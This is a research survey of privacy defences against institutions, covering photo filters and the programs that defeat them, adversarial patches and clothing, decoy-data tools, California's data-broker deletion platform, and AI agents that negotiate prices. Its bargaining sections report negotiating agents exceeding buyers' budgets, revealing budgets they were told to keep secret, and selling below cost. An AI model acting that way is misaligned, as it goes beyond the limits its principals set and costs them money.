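Without the key, ARFP's protection against BINN fell from 91.2% to 41.2%. It fell to 24.5% when the developers skipped training the filter against a simulated restoration program. That leaves some doubt about how well ARFP would work against a restoration program unlike the one used in training. Still, the result weakens the case that an adaptive opponent always wins. It doesn't address the argument about waiting, because the recognition models in the tests already existed.

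*Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that the cropping and resizing in any recognition system remove much of the effect of earlier filters, and it presents a filter designed to survive them. In a test with 25 people, a model trained on unprotected pictures recognised 72.8% of new pictures. This fell to 37.0% when the training pictures had an earlier filter and to 6.8% when they had the new one, close to the 4% expected from guessing.

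But this test assumes the company trains its model from scratch. Both opponents in the 2021 paper start with a model already trained to compare faces, as a real company probably would. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) is about the vulnerability of such protection to models with earlier training.

Protection also survived well in *AEGIS* (2025), which concerns three-dimensional avatars made from people's faces. One version of the filter kept the average rate of successful matches below 5% after 49 kinds of image processing, including blurring, compression and restoration, and the highest rate was 15%. But these treatments were general-purpose, and an adaptive opponent would train on the filter itself.

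### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

Artists have the same problem with published work. Glaze alters a picture so that an image generator has difficulty learning the artist's style. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator by making it associate the style with unrelated things. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple, widely available image processing could defeat all the existing protections against imitation of an artist's style. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive program that learns what the alterations look like from publicly available examples, detects them in other pictures and removes them. The program detected 99.98% of the pictures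 protected by Nightshade and did not wrongly flag any unprotected ones. These figures do not measure how completely it restores a picture.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed relies on the alterations being more regular than the pictures they protect. This regularity lets a single model recognise several filters. Pleimling and colleagues compared LightShed with general-purpose image models on Mist, another filter for artists. The general-purpose models got better results, although they had not been trained on Mist.

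Detecting the protection without removing it does less harm to artists than removing it. Nightshade's developers meant it to deter companies from using pictures without permission, so a company that detects Nightshade and leaves the picture out is doing what the artist wanted. Someone whose online pictures were all protected would also get what they wanted if the company discarded those pictures.

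LightShed's developers released their code only on request and for research, according to the project page. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, called the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses", which sounds like the arms race that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues rule out. New defenses can help protect an artist's future pictures, but not those that companies have already collected. Artists may still gain more from new defenses than people hiding their faces do, because an artist's style can change a good deal in ten years and new work may be worth more than old.

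### What temporary protection is worth

In tests of Fawkes and LowKey, one round of extra training was enough for a model to recognise people it had never seen before, with no analyst involved. These results contradict the argument by Lagogiannis and colleagues that countermeasures take an analyst's attention for each person. On their account, even a filter that eventually fails may make mass surveillance more expensive, because it slows down systems built to process millions of faces automatically.

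Cleaning pictures one by one would be more expensive. Clearview has collected 30 billion of them, according to the digital rights group EFF, so at a hypothetical tenth of a cent each, cleaning them all would cost $30 million. But a company with a good detector would need to clean only the pictures the detector flagged. Users may have a better chance if so few people use filters that companies don't bother to adapt. Even then, companies will replace their models for other reasons, and the filters may not work against the new ones.

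Partial protection suits some people better than others. Lagogiannis and colleagues give the example of an activist who posts under a pseudonym and wants to delay identification. A filter that works for six months may be worth having for that person. The same filter could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner, especially if they would not have posted the picture without it.

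How much protection remains after an attack also varies. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) reports that a filter cut the similarity between a person's face and an image generator's copies from 0.498 to 0.220, and that cleaning the pictures raised it to 0.375, undoing a little over half of the effect. In tests of other filters, *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that a generator could reproduce the person's face once software had cleaned the pictures.

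Lagogiannis and colleagues also value filters as protest and for their plausible deniability. A filter can serve as protest even if it doesn't work, but deniability is harder to keep when software can detect Fawkes and LowKey almost without error. AuraMask looks like an ordinary Instagram filter, which could convince a person that the user chose it for its look, but automated detection doesn't depend on the user's reason for choosing a filter.

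### Disguise in front of the camera

When people alter their appearance instead of their photographs, the operator of a camera has to choose a recognition model before they walk past, and they can try a different disguise the next day. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this kind of evasion favours the individual.

The advantage lasts only if the system makes its decision at once and keeps no image of anyone it does not recognise. Sainsbury's says its own system keeps no such images. If an operator stores the footage, the wearer cannot change the disguise recorded in it, just as they cannot change a photograph they have already posted. IAPP's *Clearview AI says 'deblur,' 'mask removal' tools aid police surveillance* reports that when Clearview had 10 billion photographs, it was already developing tools to sharpen blurred pictures and fill in the part of a face behind a mask, but the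 article gives no measure of how well they work. People in disguise also have to guess when to change it, because they cannot tell whether a camera has recognised them.

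## Clothing, false data and deletion requests

People who cannot control how a camera's pictures are used can still change what it records. Researchers have tested printed glasses, patches and whole outfits for this. Other tools target the data companies collect. Browser extensions mix false searches and clicks with a person's real ones, and deletion services send companies legal requests to erase the person's data.

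### Glasses, patches and clothing

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on the frames of glasses to mislead face recognition networks. One male researcher wearing the glasses passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of pictures, though success varied widely with the wearer and the person imitated. The test conditions favored the wearers. The researchers could inspect the networks, which distinguished between at most 143 people. They took the pictures in a room without outside windows, with the wearers standing at a fixed distance and moving their heads only slightly.

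Much of the later work is about person detectors, which find the people in a picture without identifying them. An institution may run a detector first, then use other software to count, follow or identify the people detected. Someone the detector misses may escape those steps too. But a system that detects faces directly does not need a person detector, so a patch on the chest probably does nothing against it.

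In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé described an early printed patch, a cardboard square that a person held in front of their body. They designed it to mislead a single detector, YOLOv2, and reported that it did not work well on detectors with a very different design.

A pattern that works on a screen may fail in a street, even against the detector it was designed to fool. *AdvScene* (2026) calls changes in viewpoint, light, distance and printing a central difficulty. From far away, the pattern covers only a few of the camera's pixels and its detail is lost. When the wearer turns, the pattern appears squashed or is hidden from the camera. Printing and lighting change its colours, and folds in the cloth distort its shape.

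*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed patches 24 centimetres square, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper describes this as a moderate distance and as evidence of robustness, but a camera on a ceiling or a lamp post is usually farther away.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a larger test of detectors with various defences against patches. It used photographs of 30 kinds of patch, taken at distances of up to 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles from the front to the side. The detectors' average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew. The score was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within about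 30 degrees of straight ahead than at other angles. A patch therefore helps most when the wearer is close to the camera and facing it.

Distance also makes such tests hard to interpret. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used cut-out figures and found that the detector missed more of them as the camera moved back, even those without a patch. A test without unpatched figures for comparison would attribute the detector's own failures to the patch. The paper's patches kept some effect at extreme angles, but it describes the performance of such patches in general as "erratic".

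Patterned clothing covers more of the body, so part of the pattern faces the camera from most sides, but its effect still depends on how the wearer moves. *AdvSerial* (2026) compared two earlier designs, AdvTexture and AdvReal, in physical tests that measured how often a detector found the wearer. The detector found people without the patterns every time.

| Movement | AdvTexture | AdvReal |
|---|---|---|
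| Standing | 8% | 14% |
| Sneaking | 17% | 12% |
| Turning round | 22% | 23% |
| Running | 49% | 42% |
| Walking | 53% | 57% |
| Swinging the arms | 61% | 52% |

A detector also has more than one chance to find someone, because a camera records many frames. If it had an independent 8% chance in each frame, it would find the person at least once in 30 frames about 92% of the time. The real probability would be lower because frames resemble one another, but most people who pass a camera are walking, and the detector found walking people about half the time.

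The institution can add a camera at another angle, switch to a different detector, or run software that finds patches and removes them from the picture before detection. One such program, PAD, did well on digitally altered pictures but sometimes mistook people for patches in the physical tests. Even if the software misses someone in a loud pattern, a security guard watching the screen may well remember them.

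### False searches and false clicks

Obfuscation means adding false or irrelevant data so that the true data are harder to use. In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum argue that people have few other options. They cannot work, bank or keep in touch with friends without leaving data behind, they cannot see what companies do with the data, and refusing the terms usually means losing the service. They can add noise without the company's consent or a new law. The book compares this to the strips of foil that bombers dropped in the Second World War, which filled enemy radar screens with false echoes and hid the aircraft for the few minutes they needed.

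TrackMeNot, which Nissenbaum and Daniel Howe released in 2006, is a browser extension that sends made-up queries to search engines in the background. AdNauseam, from 2014, blocks the ads on a page and clicks on all of them, so the clicks no longer show what the user likes.

Search engines can filter out decoy queries if they differ enough from real ones. Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, trained ordinary classification software on the earlier searches of people in a leaked search log. The software then picked out about half of their later real searches from among TrackMeNot's decoys and mistook almost none of the decoys for real searches. Finding half may be enough to expose someone, since five out of ten searches for a disease would still give them away.

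*Harpo* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns by trial and error which false page visits will most distort a profile. With Harpo running, more than 40% of the interests that advertising systems inferred were wrong. For the same amount of extra browsing, it was up to 16 times as effective as earlier tools and harder to detect. However, the profiling systems in the tests had not been trained on Harpo's output.

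The evidence for AdNauseam is weaker. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that AdNauseam's developers had tested it with advertisements bought through Google, and that Google's systems counted many of the automatic clicks as genuine. Google replied that it filters out the vast majority of such activity. A click that gets past the filter costs an advertiser money, but it does not show that the user's profile has become less accurate.

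That cost is one of the main objections to obfuscation. The advertiser who pays for a false click may be a small shop that has never tracked anybody, and the extra traffic uses electricity and bandwidth. Others object that obfuscation is a form of lying. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that it can be right to mislead someone who has no good claim to the truth, and that the waste has to be weighed against what the tracking itself consumes. Their reply about honesty seems stronger than their reply about waste, at least when such a shop pays for the click.

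False data can also harm the person it is meant to protect. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in 2006 that TrackMeNot's list of search words included "bomb". A company that trusts a profile full of wrong interests may refuse the user something because of a search they never made.

Google, which runs both an advertising business and the most widely used browser, removed AdNauseam from its Chrome extension store in January 2017, citing the store's rules. People could still install the extension by other means, but few would take the trouble.

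### Asking companies to delete

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business to delete their personal data or to stop selling and sharing it. These rights matter most against data brokers, companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers reported 58 million deletion requests and 99 million opt-outs for 2024, according to *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026). *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that most brokers received fewer than 60,000 requests, while a few received more than 20 million. About a quarter of the registered brokers told the state they had received no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

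One reason is the work involved. In late 2025, two computer science students on van Kempen's team tried to send every broker registered in California a deletion request in the name of an invented man and an opt-out request in the name of an invented woman. The 322 deletion requests that got through took about 25 hours, and the 358 opt-outs took about 20. Only 97 brokers reported what they had done about the deletion request. Many of the others may have thought the confirmation page on their website was a sufficient response.

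The law forbids brokers to check the identity of people who opt out, but 22% did so anyway. Three brokers began sending advertising to the invented people. Another sent a sample of its records, which included data about real people. Some brokers (2.5%) replied that they had deleted the man's data, although he did not exist. Because both people were invented, the study could not measure whether brokers delete real people's data, and some brokers may have ignored the requests as suspicious.

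An earlier study, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), used a real person's details to ask brokers what they knew about that person. More than 40% never answered, and some of those that did asked for details they had not previously collected, so someone who tries to get their data back may end up giving brokers more of it.

Some of the difficulty looks deliberate. Stanford's *Study finds only 9% of data brokers follow California’s privacy law* (2026) describes a review of 522 brokers' privacy policies, which found that 64% of the brokers added obstacles such as confusing pages, repeated forms or excessive identity checks. The 9% in the title are the brokers that published all the figures the law requires about the requests they receive. CalMatters (2026) reported on 35 brokers whose deletion pages had contained code that hid the pages from search engines. Much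 of that code was gone by May 2026, after journalists had written about it.

Californians can appoint an authorised agent to send the requests for them. For deletion requests, the broker may still ask for proof that the person gave permission. Commercial deletion services charge roughly $20 to $300 a year to search brokers' sites for records about the customer, send the requests automatically and check the results later.

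He, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, had 71 people subscribe to four of these services for a month. The services succeeded in removing 48.2% of the records they found. But when participants checked the records, only 41.1% were about them. Most of the rest belonged to people with similar details, such as the same name. If the services were as likely to remove participants' own records as other people's, only about 20% of the records found were both about the participant and removed by the end of the month. More than three quarters of the participants were students, who may have fewer or less typical records than older people.

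A service that claims to cover more brokers is not necessarily better. Kanary had the longest list of the four and the worst performance. Only ten brokers appeared on the lists of all ten services that He and colleagues examined, so two services may cover quite different brokers.

Consumer Reports used 32 volunteers to test seven services on 13 people-search sites, where anyone can look up a name. The best two, EasyOptOuts and Optery, had success rates of 65% and 68%. All seven together removed only 35% of the listings within four months, according to The Record. Volunteers in New York, which has no comparable privacy law, did slightly better than those in California. With 16 people in each state, the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that California's law was helping.

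### California's deletion platform

In response, the state created a website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which sends one request to every registered broker. It opened to residents in January 2026, and brokers have had to act on the requests since 1 August. At the students' pace, writing separately to 650 brokers would take about 50 hours.

A user enters a few identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. The platform turns them into scrambled codes, and each broker scrambles its own records the same way and looks for matches. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) explains that brokers must collect the requests at least every 45 days and then delete the data within another 45 days, including anything inferred about the person. If a broker later buys the same data, the broker must delete it again in the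 next round, without a new request.

The platform had 242,000 sign-ups after eight weeks, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*. By mid-August it had more than 475,000, according to *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026), from Governor Newsom's office. Tobin's *What the Count Counts* (2026) reports that on 24 November the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, announced over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions for each. Those users are still under 2% of the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet.

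CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) says that 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. It describes these as results from the first three months, though only about two months had passed since brokers were required to start.

All these figures come from the brokers. For each request, a broker reports that it has deleted the record, that the law exempts the data, that it found no match, or that it has stopped selling the data but not deleted it because the identifiers matched several people. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that "deleted" covers only non-exempt data. Brokers can keep data the person gave them directly, and they can keep backup copies until someone uses them again. Tobin, who writes for a company that sells a privacy app, adds that deleting a single phone number counts the same as deleting a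 life history.

Brokers told van Kempen's team that they had deleted data about a man who did not exist, so a report of deletion is weak evidence on its own. Independent audits begin only in 2028. Meanwhile, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asks residents to request their files from large brokers before and after the August deadline and compare the two. This would test whether the brokers had actually deleted the data, which the official figures leave open.

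The platform also cannot reach brokers that have not registered. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* describes gaps between state registries, and He and colleagues found that 71.7% of the brokers covered by deletion services were not on any official list, though some of these may not legally be data brokers. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that even registered firms do not always describe themselves correctly.

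The penalty is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days would owe $6 million. Fines so far have been much smaller because most were for failing to register, and one of the larger ones was $56,600. In August 2026 the agency fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker that had registered late and had allegedly asked people for part of their Social Security number before they could opt out.

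California is expanding the right to deletion. Under the old law, a business other than a data broker could keep data it had bought from someone else, even after a customer asked it to delete everything. From January 2027, it must delete that data as well, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

### Hiding data or having them deleted

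Deletion removes data that a company already has, which photo filters and decoy searches can't do because they work only on new data. Photo filters also tend to become less effective over time, whereas a broker that ignores a deletion request faces a fine that grows every day. DROP requires no technical skill, so it is more useful to most people than any clothing.

But the right to deletion works only where someone enforces it. Texans cannot use DROP, and Californians cannot use it to make a shop abroad delete their face data. Public records are exempt, so a home address stays in the property register. Obfuscation and disguise need nobody's cooperation, so people can still use them when their government is unwilling to help or is the one watching them.

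Giving false data can also make deletion requests harder. To have a record deleted, a person must give the identifiers the broker has for them. Someone who has used a different false email address for every shop will be harder to match, and if there is no match, DROP will report that no record was found. The person then can't tell whether the broker knows too little about them to do harm or has their data under another name.

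### Face recognition turned on officials

Individuals sometimes use facial recognition to identify officials who hide their faces. Many US immigration officers covered their faces during raids in 2025. *Politico* reported in August that year that Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, was running a project to name them. The project used AI to fill in the hidden part of a face, then searched for the result with tools such as PimEyes. Skinner said it had identified at least 20 officers.

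The filled-in part of such a face is a guess. In January 2026 an immigration officer in Minneapolis shot and killed a woman in her car, and people online shared AI-made pictures of what the masked officer supposedly looked like, along with a name. The name was wrong, and it led strangers to the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri, neither of whom was involved in the shooting.

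Who gets hurt by a mistaken match depends partly on which photographs the software searches. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald built a website that compared a photograph with official portraits of Los Angeles police officers, which the city had released under public records law. A mistake there would probably name another officer, while a search of the whole internet could wrongly name anybody. The shopper whom Sainsbury's wrongly turned away could at least complain to the shop and to Facewatch. Someone wrongly named online by strangers would have to identify them and sue them for defamation, and by then the mistake may have spread too far to correct.

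Legislators have responded in opposite ways. In June 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation, punishable by up to five years in prison. The intent requirement would matter a great deal because journalists also name officers. In September 2025, California passed a law banning masks for most police, including federal officers. A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing it against federal officers in February 2026 because it did not apply to California's own state police.

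## Bargaining between agents of unequal capability

Photo filters, false data and deletion requests limit what an institution knows about someone, but a customer who wants a lower price needs the company's agreement. Both can now have AI agents negotiate for them. In most experiments, the more capable agent got a better deal for its side, but the size of the gain depended on whether it was buying or selling.

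### How an agent bargains

Most bargaining agents are general-purpose language models with written instructions. The instructions contain a goal (such as getting the lowest price), a limit (such as a budget) and some facts about the product. They may also include rules of conduct, such as keeping the budget secret. The agent exchanges messages with the other side in ordinary language, and after each reply it can accept the offer, make a counteroffer or leave. Nobody has to program its tactics, because the model has learned how people haggle from its training text.

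Suppose a shop lists a sofa at $500 but would take $380, and a buyer would pay up to $460. The gap between these reservation prices is a surplus of $80. Each agent knows only its own side's reservation price. The buyer's agent opens at $350 and the shop's agent answers with $480. They move to $390 and $450, then the shop's agent offers $430 and the buyer's agent accepts. The buyer keeps $30 of the surplus, but would have kept $50 if its agent had held out for $410.

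Researchers often score such a deal by its price reduction rate, the discount as a share of the retail price:

$$\text{price reduction rate} = \frac{\text{retail price} - \text{agreed price}}{\text{retail price}}$$

The rate is 14% at $430 and 18% at $410. The difference of four percentage points is worth a quarter of the surplus here. The rate is popular because anyone who knows the two prices can calculate it. Calculating the division of the surplus requires both reservation prices, which outsiders rarely know unless they set them for an experiment.

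### Agents that negotiate bills

Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, describes agents in the United States that search their users' bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions, then press customer service departments for lower bills. Insurers and telecoms companies had profited from customers who never asked for a lower price. Such customers may be paying well above the lowest price the company would accept, so even an agent that bargains badly could save them money just by asking.

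Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), Meta says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created one in the first month and a half. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, had his agent phone companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate another down, which saved him about $500 a year. The agent also found that shirts he had bought for about $70 had since gone on sale. The store refused to match the lower price, so the agent suggested wording to request a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. He told NPR he would never have thought of asking.

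CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a similar case. Megan Roszak, a business founder in San Francisco, recovered $250 by having an agent return online purchases, a chore she used to neglect.

Companies that sell bill negotiation publish figures that sound higher. Rocket Money's *Best Bill Negotiation Services 2026* advertises a 90% success rate and an average saving of $105 per bill. The company takes 35% to 60% of the savings, which would leave the customer with between $42 and $68. Pine, which sells an AI agent for such chores, advertises a 93% success rate, more than $3 million saved and 53,726 customers on its page *lower your bills*. If the savings and the customer count cover the same people, the average saving is about $56 each before fees, less than a third of the $180 a year in the page's example. Some of those customers may have wanted help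 with something other than a bill.

Lindsey and Roszak are two satisfied customers, and the percentages come from advertising, so none of this is independent evidence of what a typical user saves. To know what the agent added, one would also need to know how much customers save when they make the call themselves.

People do seem to be using agents where sludge is common. According to Pine, the five companies its users most often wanted help with in 2025 were Xfinity, AT&T, Verizon, Spectrum and T-Mobile, all of which sell phone or internet service. These companies also have many customers, so the list does not show that they treat people worse than other companies do.

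### An early test with nine models

Experiments can isolate the effect of the agent by changing only the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, did this with nine models, from the old GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the strongest at the time. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes), had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller, and used 50 of the products in the tests.

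Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller's agent was told the estimated cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the biggest discount it could. It made the first offer, and the two then took turns for up to 30 rounds. A separate model checked the conversation for the latest price and whether the buyer had accepted. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself.

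Each pair bargained over each product with five different budgets. The largest was 20% above the retail price and the smallest was 20% below the seller's cost. With the smallest budget, a deal was impossible unless one of the agents disobeyed its instructions, so the right move was to walk away.

The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the choice of buyer model changed the average price reduction rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, the choice of seller model changed it by up to 14.9 points. GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator of the nine, so these figures alone do not show what happens against a strong opponent. A smaller comparison with DeepSeek-R1, covering 39 negotiations that all the pairs completed successfully, does show this.

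| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average price reduction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, a buyer who used GPT-3.5 instead of the same model lost about three percentage points, or about $31 on a $1,000 laptop. A seller who made the same switch against a buyer using DeepSeek-R1 lost about 11 points, or $112.

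The fall of up to 14% that Zhu and colleagues describe as the seller's lost profit is a fall in the average amount the buyer paid. Profit would fall more steeply, because the seller's costs stay the same. If the $1,000 laptop cost the shop $800, then with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides the shop would sell it for $939 and make $139. With GPT-3.5 selling, it would get $826 and make $26, about 80% less.

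The paper does not explain why the seller's model matters more. One possible reason is that bargaining starts from a retail price both agents know. A capable seller's agent can stay close to that price, and the buyer's agent cannot tell how much lower the seller could go. A weak seller's agent grants large discounts even when the buyer's agent does little to bargain for them.

A seller's total profit depends on how many deals it closes as well as how much it makes on each one. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but closed few deals. GPT-4.1 held its prices fairly well and still closed enough deals to earn 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Among six versions of the Qwen2.5 model, the larger ones generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

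### Broken budgets and overpayment

In these tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.3% and 5.8%. Buyers' agents never exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so the overspending fell on the buyers with the least money to spend.

More capable models were generally more reliable, but o3, a strong negotiator, exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

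When buyers had generous budgets, some of their agents paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it secret unless necessary, and the seller's agent then raised its offer towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way, but the other four models did to some extent.

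Some weak buyer agents, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price after the seller's final offer, until they reached the 30-round limit. Agents with large budgets also tended to settle early, accepting the first price within budget. Zhu and colleagues found that average discounts differed by almost nine points across budgets. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price must get a discount or go without.

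These were simulated sales with short, plain instructions, and better instructions might have prevented some of the failures. The models are also old now, but small, cheap models can still fail in this way. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over supply contracts between companies. The weakest model from each of three developers accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases on average, while the mid-range models did so in 0.6% and the best models never did.

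### Project Deal

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco for a week-long market in which AI agents traded the employees' real second-hand belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another on the company's Slack, without going back to the employees for approval.

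Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not find out which until they had completed a survey. Agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The price comparisons between Opus and Haiku therefore depend on simulated deals that nobody had to honour.

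In the two mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared what the same item sold for when different models represented the buyer and the seller. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so the seller's gain was about 13% of the mean and the buyer's saving about 12%.

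Some of the differences for single items were much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was, with the same buyer and seller. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, which had started with a higher asking price and attracted several bidders.

Judging from the published p-values, the data are compatible with a true average gain of about 30 cents to $5 for sellers and about 50 cents to $4.40 for buyers. Anthropic also warns that, because the agents chose their own trading partners, its estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

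A better model helped buyers about as much as sellers, unlike in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The market may explain the different result. The sellers were coworkers selling things they no longer wanted, and a used bike has no fixed retail price for its seller to defend. Several buyers could compete for one item, and a buyer could look at other listings. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that a better model helps one role more than the other.

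The participants hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 could also come from a mix of deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and deals that seemed unfair to the seller. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

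Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The sample is too small to distinguish no preference from a fairly strong one for Opus. The finding is worrying because these people saw the results of all four markets before they answered. An ordinary customer sees only one, and has even less chance of noticing that a better agent would have paid less.

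The sample and the design of the market limit how far the results apply. All 69 participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading cheap goods with colleagues. Some asked their agents to be nice because the other traders were colleagues, though telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices. Only 52 participants finished the survey. The agents had little information about the people they represented, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. No company took part as a seller, and Anthropic says it did not try to make the market especially competitive.

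### Do newer models favour the seller?

When two language models bargain, it can be hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which every model faces the same simulated opponent. This opponent has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and an attitude that can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Its offers follow fixed probabilistic rules, and a language model only puts them into words. Because the researchers know both reservation prices, they can calculate exactly how much of the surplus each model wins.

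Each of the 13 models tested took part in 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no deal could satisfy both sides. For the rest, the table shows the average share of the surplus that some of the models won, counting a failure to agree as zero.

| Model | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% |
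| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52% |
| Fixed rule | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

The fixed rule is a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer. It did twice as well as GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that failed to reach a deal in almost half of the cases where one was possible. The other 12 models reached a deal in at least 95% of such cases, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. A service that advertises how often it reaches a deal could therefore still get its customers poor terms.

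When they reached a deal, 12 of the 13 models won a larger share of the surplus as seller than as buyer. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points, or about $3 on the sofa with an $80 surplus. The simulator follows mirror-image rules for buyers and sellers, so the difference probably comes from how the models behave, but the researchers do not establish the cause. The difference is small compared with the 17 points between the best and worst of the 12 newer models, or the 50 points between the best and GPT-4o-mini.

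Other tests suggest that the seller's advantage depends on the model. When Liang and Xu put the same model on both sides, the buyer won 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where neither side had inside information, the seller had almost no advantage with three of the five models and a moderate one with the other two.

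A developer's reputation for strong models was also a poor guide in the supply contract tests. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in the study, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other developers' best models. All these shares depend heavily on the set-up. Liang and Xu told the agents how costly delay was for each side, and those figures explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus.

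Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the seller's *model* matters more than the buyer's. Newer models provide some support for this. When Liang and Xu replaced the GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept GPT-5.2 as the seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. When the two models swapped roles, the division moved about 17 points in the buyer's favor. This implies that using the weaker model as the seller reduced the seller's share by roughly 14 points, about five times the buyer's loss from using it. The comparison involves only two models from one developer, so it does not show that the pattern is general.

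### When the seller is a company

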